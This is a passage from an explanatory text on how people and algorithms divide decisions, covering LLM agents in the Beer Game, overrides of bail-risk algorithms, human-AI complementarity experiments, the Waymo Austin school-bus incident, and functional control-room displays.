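| Students, Dallas | 20.46 | 17.58 | 0.221 |
| Students, Wisconsin | 30.91 | 19.83 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.07 | 20.70 | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.73 | 11.12 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 13.88 | 11.88 | 0.018 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.29 | 9.50 | 0.042 |

With only local information, both reasoning models had lower medians than either replication group had with the shared data, but GPT-4.1 did not. The students in the original experiment did slightly better with the chart than GPT-5 did without it.

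The diagonal comparison gives a person the wide view and a machine a local one. For the Wisconsin students and GPT-5, the results are 19.83 and 13.88, so the person is worse by 5.95. If both have the wide view, the person is worse by 7.95. The diagonal comparison understates this gap because the machine lacks the wide view, which would improve its result by 2.00.

How much a wider view helps also depends on who receives it. Shared data lowered the median by 11.08 for the Wisconsin students, 7.61 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.00 for GPT-5. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5 was already closer to 6.7 and had less room to improve.

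In every set-up, the models made the same mistake as people by giving less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock, and the swings in their orders grew along the chain. A fixed rule with no language model avoided that mistake. At each stage, the rule multiplies average recent demand by the delivery time and adds any backlog to get a target. It then subtracts the stock on hand and everything still due from the supplier, and orders the difference. Jiang and colleagues found no significant growth in the swings under this rule (p = 0.37). They count this against the rule because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, but it would be an advantage in running a real supply chain.

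The non-significant result agrees with the theory, though it doesn't prove that there was no growth at all. It also fits the plant simulation in which Alhazmi's nine-rule script kept every run going without any reasoning model. In the Beer Game, knowing to count the beer on order seems to matter more than seeing the whole chain or being human.

The comparison between people and models has several weaknesses. The models played for 20 weeks and the original students for 48, so the students' mistakes had more time to build up. Jiang and colleagues told each model to minimise its own costs, whereas Croson and Donohue paid students according to the team's costs. The people were all students, some of the Dallas students played from home, and nobody tested the people and the models side by side. A direct comparison, in which student teams will play by the same rules as the models, is in preparation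 for *MANGO Arena* (2026), a similar test with supply disruptions.

Variance is also an incomplete measure of performance. A player who orders four cases every week has zero variance, even if customers are waiting for beer.

### What the chain costs

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured total cost instead. They compared AI agents with student teams from 12 classes at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in all. The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, and its total cost was up to 80 per cent lower than the student teams'.

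This set-up also had improved instructions, shared data and limits on what the agents could order. However, even without these additions and with only local information, the same model's costs were 77 per cent lower than the students'. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from replacing the students with the model, and very little from the wider view. With local information, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students'. Long and colleagues sometimes describe the results as better than human experts, but they did not test any experts.

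Older models did far worse than people. Long and colleagues put the models' costs at about twice the students' in one passage and about ten times in another. The lower figure fits the rest of their results better. GPT-5 mini's costs were 70 per cent lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, which puts GPT-4o mini's at about 2.2 times the students'. A similar calculation puts Llama 3.3 70B's costs at three to four times the students'.

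*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier account of the experiment by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported that the newer reasoning models often raised their stock, including beer on order, to a target level, which is essentially the rule that theory recommends. The older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

Depending on the model, a machine can therefore perform much better or much worse than a student team with the same information. A result for one model is weak evidence of how another will perform.

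### Choosing what to share

Long and colleagues tested the effect of a wider view by adding an orchestrator, an agent that could see the whole chain. In this test, the orchestrator only passed on information and left the ordering to the four agents.

Sharing the current week's customer demand improved every model's results. Costs fell by about 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. With this number, the manufacturer can see what customers are actually buying, undistorted by three other players' reactions. Sending the leader's position to every car in a line works in much the same way.

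The orchestrator then shared five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse than when they had only the current demand. Long and colleagues think the extra information distracted these models, though they don't test this separately. An ideal decision maker would have ignored the extra information, so these models, like the basketball fans, don't meet Blackwell's conditions.

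Data on stock and on beer on order helped little and often made the swings worse. In the other experiments, shared stock data reduced the swings for students and for all four of Jiang and colleagues' models, but the players in those games knew more about demand. Croson and Donohue's players, like Jiang and colleagues' models, faced a fixed and known range of demand, so they mainly lacked information about everybody's stock. In the standard game that Long and colleagues used, demand jumps from four cases a week to eight without warning and only the retailer sees this, so demand itself is the most useful fact the others lack.

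A wider view may help without including everything or reaching everybody. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* describes experiments in which only some companies in a chain shared information, yet the benefit to the whole chain could be comparable to that of full sharing.

Giving one player better judgment without better information can do harm. Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning model into a supply chain of weaker models. When it replaced the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer and nobody shared data, its own costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. This may partly result from the instruction to minimise one's own costs. When the players shared their data, the conflict between the model's costs and the chain's costs disappeared. A single reasoning model in the retailer's position, however, saw customer demand directly and moderately steadied the chain's orders even without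 shared data. Reasoning models in all four positions brought a clearer improvement.

These experiments test what happens when local decision makers get a wider view, which is an alternative to sending the decision upward. None of them included a supervisor above the chain who could change the players' orders.

### Good on average, unreliable in single runs

A model with a low average cost can still have expensive runs. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times in a 25-week game. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. The savings they report imply that the student teams averaged roughly 5,900 to 6,900, so a company that chose GPT-5 mini for its average could still have had higher costs than with students. Qwen-3 4B was steadier, with an average of 1,585 and a worst run of 2,847.

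The instability grew along the chain and over time. With identical demand in every run, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the distributor's and manufacturer's varied a lot. The spread remained even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common one didn't help, which suggests that the instability came from the model's ordering policy and not just from random variation between answers.

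A spending limit cut Qwen-3 4B's worst cost by 45 per cent and halved the relative spread of its costs. The limit only restricted what the agents could do, without giving them new information or improving their reasoning. If an experiment adds a wider view and a spending limit together, researchers therefore can't attribute the whole gain to the view.

Training produced the largest improvement. Long and colleagues trained one shared version of Qwen-3 4B on simulated games, using experience from all four positions, and then put a copy at each position with only local information. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst run cost 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's experience and costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

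Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback about the whole system's costs. But the version behind their main results scored each order by the later costs of the position that placed it. Unlike the separately trained models, this version clearly had experience pooled from the whole chain, which its agents could use during the game without a live view of the other positions.

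## Do people use well what they know and the algorithm does not?

Nobody in the Beer Game experiments could overrule the players, but many organisations let a person overrule an algorithm. They usually do this because the person may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on past behaviour gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the formula's data, and it takes no special insight to see that this one makes the trip unlikely.

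Automated pricing can go wrong just as obviously. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe failures of programs that set prices by tracking competitors. One left a textbook priced at $23 million, and another left thousands of products priced at a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who had looked at those prices would have stopped them.

Some of Meehl's contemporaries wanted much more room for judgment than this. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, thought it a fallacy to predict that a particular delinquent will reoffend because 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes do. If every person is unique, any case might contain an exception like Meehl's broken leg. The usual reply is that people who look for exceptions see too many of them.

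### When overriding pays

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions (the figures are invented). Twenty of the cases contain a broken leg, and the formula gets them all wrong. It gets 90% of the other 980 right. A supervisor spots 18 of the broken legs, but also overrides 50 ordinary cases that merely look exceptional. Those 50 overrides turn about 45 right decisions into wrong ones and 5 wrong ones into right ones, a net loss of 40 that outweighs the 18 gained on the broken legs. To improve on the formula, the supervisor could override at most 22 ordinary cases.

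If both kinds of mistake cost the same, an override pays only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Unequal costs move the threshold. Let p be the probability that the formula is wrong, L the loss from leaving a wrong decision alone and F the loss from overturning a right one. An override then pays when

p > F / (F + L)

If missing a leak is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown, the operator should shut the plant down whenever the chance of a leak is above 10 per cent. Most of an operator's overrides can therefore turn out to be needless even if each was the right decision given what the operator knew.

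For quantities, such as how much stock to order, whether a person's corrections improve on the formula depends on two variances. Let V be the variance of the corrections that the person's private information would justify, and N the variance of the errors in the corrections the person actually makes. Leaving the formula alone adds V to the average squared error. Applying the person's corrections in full adds N instead, if those errors are unrelated to everything else. Discretion therefore helps only if V is greater than N, meaning that the private information removes more error than the person's mistakes add.

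A person who fails this test may still know something useful, and their corrections can help if they are applied only in part. If a fraction w of each correction is applied, the loss is (1 − w)²V + w²N, which is lowest at w = V/(V + N). With V = 100 and N = 300, applying the corrections in full triples the loss from 100 to 300, but applying a quarter of each lowers it to 75.

### Bail judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) studied 62 of them in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release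 and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

The law gave the judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Even so, comparing a judge with the algorithm is difficult, because a lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one without being any worse at predicting it. Nobody can observe, either, what a detained defendant would have done if released.

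Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by moving the cut-off on the risk score so that the algorithm's release rate matched each judge's before comparing the two. For the second, they relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given score, so the outcomes of their cases show roughly what would happen if every defendant below that score went free.

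On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than releasing defendants at random, though the second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if all defendants had been released. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that roughly 9 per cent of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean that the judges were on the whole detaining the safer defendants.

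The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

The judges had little private information. They usually decided from a printed report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Their extra information was mostly the parts of that report the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any warning from a pretrial services officer. The study is therefore strong evidence about people who have a few extra facts on paper, but weaker evidence about a field operator who can walk over to the vessel and look at it.

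### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better one. The standard for the better group was low, since it included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. Together, these judges still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the rest had 3.5 points more.

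To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a program to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts behind the risk score. The two imitations would have produced almost the same amount of misconduct, so both groups were using those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, and the worse judges did worse than theirs. The better judges had usually noticed something when they departed from their habits, while the worse judges were mostly adding noise.

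Some of that noise comes from judges' reactions to earlier, unrelated cases. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while already out on release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, but over the following four shifts the worse judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra caution did not detectably reduce misconduct among the defendants they released.

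The worse judges also held an out-of-state address or the lack of a telephone number against defendants, although neither predicted much about misconduct. They gave too little weight to the officers' warnings, which did predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

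The better judges may also have succeeded partly because they set release conditions that prevent misconduct. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. To that extent, they were reducing the risk of misconduct rather than predicting it better. As in Alhazmi's plant, the effect of what deciders are allowed to do is hard to separate from the effect of what they know.

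Judges also follow or reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to private information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A release that goes wrong, for example, may be easier to defend if the algorithm advised it.

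Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use what they know any better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct by defendants barely changed.

### Spare parts and new products

A retailer of car parts ran a field experiment on whether its merchants should be able to override a decision tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

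A likely reason is that the tool has only a short and misleading sales history for a growing product, while a merchant may have heard what garages are asking for. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the history already contains most of what the merchant knows. In the terms used above, V is large for new products and small for old ones, and N may be about the same for both. The company could keep most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for growing products, a simple rule for choosing the cases a person sees.

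### When the algorithm's own inputs are wrong

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, computed from county records. The staff used it in deciding whether to send an investigator. For a time, the software wrongly filled in zeros for some records, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and checked what the staff had done.

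The staff had caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of the cases where it should have been higher, and in around 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported these decisions. Among the families investigated, more than half of those whose score should have been higher later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

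Scores that were too high caused more trouble. The software labelled the calls it scored as riskiest as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls with this label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake, so they resisted some of the false labels. Some of the wrongly labelled families they visited may have needed a visit anyway.

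These results don't show that the staff would beat a working algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judge the staff by how well they agreed with the repaired score, which is only a prediction. That score was also calculated from later versions of the records. If an investigation had meanwhile identified a different adult as the perpetrator, the "correct" score could partly result from the decision it is meant to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have mattered less than the false zeros.

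The share of the riskiest cases that staff investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the tool arrived, so they did not simply ignore the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good result to working conditions. The staff heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they could see the family history that the software had read as zero. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. It is an open question whether people who start work with the score would check the records as often.

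A bail judge who overrides a working algorithm has to find the rare case in which a few extra facts outweigh a good statistical summary. The hotline staff instead had to notice that the summary did not match the file, which is closer to spotting an obvious error, such as a $23 million price on a textbook.

### Experiments that control who knows what

In the field, researchers can rarely tell exactly what a person knew, but in an experiment they can control it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled many such experiments in 2024. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports that, in the pooled results, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, especially in tasks that called for a decision.

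That average needs careful interpretation. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) had already complained that many experiments gave people no chance to help. Some used untrained online workers for expert tasks. Others made sure that the person knew nothing the machine didn't, and if V is zero, discretion can only add noise.

Angelova and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing an AI's predictions made professional radiologists more likely to be right on average only if they also received contextual information about the patient.

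McLaughlin and Spiess gave people and an algorithm equally useful information. Their 1,083 online participants each decided which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. Two facts together determined whether an applicant was good: the job they had applied for, which only the participant saw, and their personality type, which only the algorithm saw. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Decisions based on either fact alone can be correct at most 76 per cent of the time.

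Participants who got no recommendations scored only 69.5 per cent. They seem to have matched their choices to the odds, hiring about 60 per cent of sales applicants because about 60 per cent were good. Matching is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas hiring every applicant would be right 60 per cent of the time. The extra errors are almost pure noise, since the participants had the relevant fact and understood it.

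The others received recommendations from one of four algorithms:

| What the algorithm recommended | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 69.5% |
| the best choice for all applicants of that personality type | 76.2% |
| the same, but silent where the job should decide | 78.8% |
| the best choice for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| the same, but silent where the job should decide | 80.1% |

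The first algorithm makes as few mistakes as any algorithm can without knowing the job. It was the worst adviser of the four because part of its advice concerned engineers, whom participants could judge without help. The algorithm that ignored engineers would do no better than the first if it decided alone, but it advised people on the cases where they were unsure. Participants correctly overrode it for most engineers and followed it more often in other cases.

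This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a person and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but the conditions were very favourable. Participants had a chart showing how the two facts combined, and a note on the screen reminded them that the algorithm had no information about the job. Operators are rarely told so plainly what information a controller lacks. Even with this help, 376 of the 961 participants with an algorithm got at least one question about the algorithm wrong, and among them the differences between the algorithms were mostly indistinguishable from noise.

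The participants also did much worse than the information allowed. With the last algorithm in the table, they made about five mistakes in 25, while an ideal decision maker would have made one.

### Measuring what each side adds

Results like these raise a practical question for anyone who wants to pair a person with a machine, which is how much each knows that the other doesn't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure. Let R stand for the best average score that an ideal decision maker could reach with given information. The value that an AI's predictions add to a person's decisions is then

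R(person's decisions and AI's predictions) − R(person's decisions)

Swapping the two gives the value that the person adds to the AI. Guo and colleagues estimate this value by training one program to predict the outcome from the first party's decisions alone and another to predict it from both parties' decisions, then comparing the programs' scores.

The measure assesses how informative a person's decisions are, not how good they are. A judge whose overrides were always wrong would score very highly, because an ideal user of that information could do the opposite. A high score therefore shows that the person's input could improve decisions, but not that the person should have the final say.

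Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. One used only features that people could understand, such as the size of the garage. The other also used two features that the experimenters had disguised with meaningless names and scales, so people could do little with them. By the new measure, the second model could add more than twice as much to people's own estimates as the first.

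People's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the second model, only slightly more than the 6.0 with the first. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI was adding something new. This suggests that the second model did offer extra information, but people needed to be shown where it was to gain much from it.

People did poorly on the same measure when they tried to spot faked videos, even with an AI's help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the judgments of 5,524 participants in an earlier study. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the information available for the task, and people's own judgments contained about 15 per cent. Judgments that people made after seeing the AI's prediction contained about 30 per cent, less than half as much as the prediction itself.

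### Shared mistakes

A second opinion is worth little if it goes wrong in the same cases as the first. If two estimates each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two has an error variance of (1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 2 per cent when r is 0.96.

Correlated errors do more damage when people are unsure how accurate the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who knows how accurate their own estimates are but has only a rough idea of the AI's accuracy. A person with full knowledge could gain from any new information in the AI's answers. This person instead wants a rule for using the AI that improves their estimates at every level of AI accuracy they think possible.

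In the main version of their model, such a rule exists exactly when

γ < δ × n

Here δ is the assumed lower bound on the covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, γ is the upper bound on the covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and n is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, the condition always holds, provided the AI's answers track the truth at all. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a more skilled person makes the condition harder to meet. For example, γ can be up to half of δ if half the variance in the person's estimates is noise, but only a tenth of δ if a tenth is noise.

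Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for a large set of questions about future events. The second correlation may reflect the data as much as the forecasters. In that set, the mean squared error was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the AI, while someone who answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

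They also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation between the AI's errors and people's negative. In that attempt, telling the AI to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments lowered the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The AI's own forecasts became less accurate, but the squared error of the combined human and AI forecasts fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. Similarly, the best adviser in the hiring game was not the best decision-maker.

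This is an argument for giving a control-room supervisor some readings that don't pass through the controller. A supervisor who sees only the controller's summary will tend to be wrong whenever the controller is, and will feel reassured because their judgment matches the controller's.

### Could the algorithm have the missing facts?

If a person does better than the algorithm because they have a fact it lacks, the organisation could try to give the algorithm that fact. In the hiring game, a program given both the job and the personality type would get all 25 applicants right, while people with the best adviser got about 20 right. In Allegheny County, much of the information that only the staff had should have been available to the algorithm too, and repairing the software supplied it.

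Sometimes the people who run the algorithm already have enough information but use it badly. Columbia Business School's *Dealing Data* describes a company whose sales staff could adjust prices locally. Their prices earned more than the ones headquarters had set, but headquarters could have raised profits by up to a further 27 per cent by using the same data to set a separate price for each market.

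Other facts are harder to supply to an algorithm. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can see how ill a patient looks but would find it difficult to put that into a database. The better bail judges may have had knowledge of this sort. Angelova and colleagues coded many of the extra facts in the printed reports and added them to the program that imitated these judges, but the judges' predictable habits still accounted for only a small part of their 1.5-point advantage. What they noticed was either missing from the coded facts or too irregular for the program to learn.

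In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has broken his leg. Broken legs could be added to the formula, but they are so rare that there would be almost no data from which to learn how much weight to give them. Every other possible mishap would have to be added too. A person can work out that someone in a plaster cast probably won't go to the cinema, even without having seen a previous case.

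A middle course is to let the person report what they see and let a program decide how much weight to give the report. Guo and colleagues' work on chest X-rays comes close to this. They took radiologists' written reports and the predictions of five image-reading models, and used blood tests to determine the correct answers. For each model, a program that combined the model's predictions with the reports could do better than one that used either alone. The radiologists did not have to judge when to overrule the model. However, the program needs enough past cases with known outcomes to learn the weights, and there may be none for a rare emergency.

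## What information reaches the supervisor, and in what form?

A supervisor in a control room knows the plant mainly through reports from the levels below. As in Findeisen's water network, these reports cover more of the system, in less detail, than the information used at lower levels. They also describe the plant as it was some time ago.

### What gets lost on the way up

Reports leave out whatever happens between readings. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the control loops acted every 36 seconds, while the AI supervisor checked the plant every two hours unless an alarm triggered an earlier check. If the flow into a vessel surges for 20 minutes without setting off an alarm, the chance that a scheduled check falls within the surge is only one in six.

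Readings at regular intervals can also mislead the supervisor. Suppose a warning lamp flashes once a second and a camera takes one picture a second. Every picture catches the lamp at the same point in its cycle, so the lamp looks always on or always off. The camera has to take pictures more often or at irregular intervals, because more pictures at the same interval would show the same thing.

Averages make general trouble easier to see and local trouble harder. Suppose 25 tanks each have a level gauge, and the gauges have independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ. The average of the 25 readings has a random error of only σ/5. If every level falls by d, the average also falls by d, so the fall is five times as large relative to the noise as on a single gauge. If only one level falls by d, the average falls by d/25, and the ratio to the noise becomes

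(d/25) ÷ (σ/5) = d/(5σ)

which is five times smaller than on that tank's own gauge. A supervisor who watches the average may therefore notice a drought before any of the tank operators, but will probably notice a leak in one tank after that tank's operator does. Showing the lowest of the 25 readings next to the average would restore some of the lost detail.

Averaging over time also makes information older. If a level rises by 1 centimetre a minute, its average over the last ten minutes is 5 centimetres below its current value, so an alarm set on that average goes off five minutes late.

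Finally, information is lost in wording the question, because the controller reduces everything it has measured to a few words and perhaps a picture. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car's question to a person was eight words long. Wording also affected Alhazmi's AI supervisor, which did better when the summary it received stated a gap it could have calculated itself.

### The Austin school bus

The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance agents respond to specific requests from a car and don't watch the cars continuously. The car's software can use or reject their advice.

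*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the case by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the road had no central divider.

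An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, without a crash.

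The car had correctly stopped based on its own readings, but drove on after a remote agent wrongly answered "No". The case shows that a remote person can misjudge something a bystander would have seen at once. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer, so it is unclear whether the picture, the question or the agent's attention was at fault.

Delay on the link is an unlikely explanation. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and the car was standing still. Delay could matter more for a moving car. At the street's limit of 35 miles an hour, a car travels almost 5 metres during a 300-millisecond round trip, not counting the time the person needs to look and decide.

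The prompt's wording could have caused problems even with a perfect picture. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent couldn't make out any signals. The prompt also leaves out what the car will do with the answer. An agent who thinks the task is just to label a picture may take less care than one who knows that "No" will send the car past children boarding a bus.

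The software could reject advice, but this didn't prevent the mistake. Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators of driverless cars in 2026. It reported that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

In earlier incidents, Waymo cars had passed school buses because of a software fault, not a wrong answer from a person. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

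The January case came after that repair. Most of the incidents that led the regulator to open a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 also came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator is reviewing whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

NTSB's findings may still change. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case in June 2026, and no final report has appeared since. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimated that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also noted that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and that Waymo refused.

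### From parts to purposes

A clearer view of the stop arms might have been enough in Austin. In a large plant, the supervisor also has to work out what thousands of readings mean for the plant as a whole. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) uses Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy for this, describing the plant at several levels, from its physical parts up to its purpose. The right-hand column below applies the levels to an imagined cooling system.

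| Level | What it describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | production requirements and safety limits | keep the reactor below its temperature limit |
| Abstract function | balances of energy and material | remove as much heat as the reaction gives off |
| General function | processes such as heat transfer | circulate coolant through a heat exchanger |
| Physical function | how each piece of equipment works | the flow a pump delivers at a given speed |
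| Physical form | layout and appearance | where the pump and its valves are |

One operator may need every level of the abstraction hierarchy within a few minutes. The levels of control, which run from the loops to the scheduling office, are different because each has its own controller.

A supervisor can move up a level to see why something is done, or down a level to see how. The pump runs to circulate coolant, and if it fails, the plant might use a standby pump or a connection to another circuit instead. A function can rely on several pieces of equipment, each of which may also serve other functions, so a list of broken parts doesn't show what the plant can still do.

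Faults at lower levels of the hierarchy explain failures at higher levels. A seized bearing explains why the pump stopped, and the stopped pump explains why the reactor is heating up. But operators can't work out from the bearing how much coolant should flow, because that depends on the system's purpose. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore want operators to start at the top level in an emergency, considering first whether the whole plant has to go into a safer state and then whether other equipment can take over the lost function. Operators would usually look for the broken part last.

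Rasmussen and Goodstein complain mainly that designers tell operators a lot about how equipment works and very little about why they designed it that way. The reasons may be recorded only in the minutes of project meetings, or known only to someone who has since changed jobs. An operator needs these reasons most when deciding whether to overrule an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. The interlock may protect against an event so rare that nobody in the control room has ever seen it.

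### Displays that show functions

Kim Vicente and Rasmussen turned the hierarchy into a method for designing displays called ecological interface design. "Ecological" refers to the operator's working environment. The display shows the equipment and its functions together and draws the relations between them, so that the operator can see when a relation no longer holds.

If water flows into a vessel at 10 litres a minute and out at 8, the contents should grow by 2 litres a minute. If they are shrinking by 1 instead, 3 litres a minute are unaccounted for. A display of the parts alone would show two flows and a level, all of which may look normal. A display that also covers the functions would show the expected change next to the actual one, and the gap would point to a leak or a faulty sensor. The designer doesn't need to have foreseen this leak, since any loss of water would create a gap.

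The method can't detect leaks that are small compared with the meters' errors. If the two flow meters have independent random errors of 0.2 litres a minute each, the difference between their readings has an error of about 0.28, so a leak of 0.1 litres a minute would be indistinguishable from meter error.

In the 1990s, Vicente and colleagues tested displays of this kind on a small simulated plant with two reservoirs. Some participants used a display that showed only the physical parts, and others used one that also showed the functional levels. In one experiment, by Pawlak and Vicente, people with the added levels detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, but they performed no better when the plant was running normally.

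This makes sense because familiar habits are enough on an ordinary day, when nobody needs to work out why a balance has failed. A company that compared two displays only during normal operation could easily conclude that the cheaper one was just as good. However, two reservoirs are much easier to draw than a refinery, and a functional display of a refinery might be hard to read.

### Alarm floods

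When the parts of a plant affect each other, one fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a cooling pump fails, the operator may get an alarm for low flow, then high temperature, then high pressure, and then more from the vessels downstream. Even if every alarm is correct, the one that identifies the cause can be hard to find among the others.

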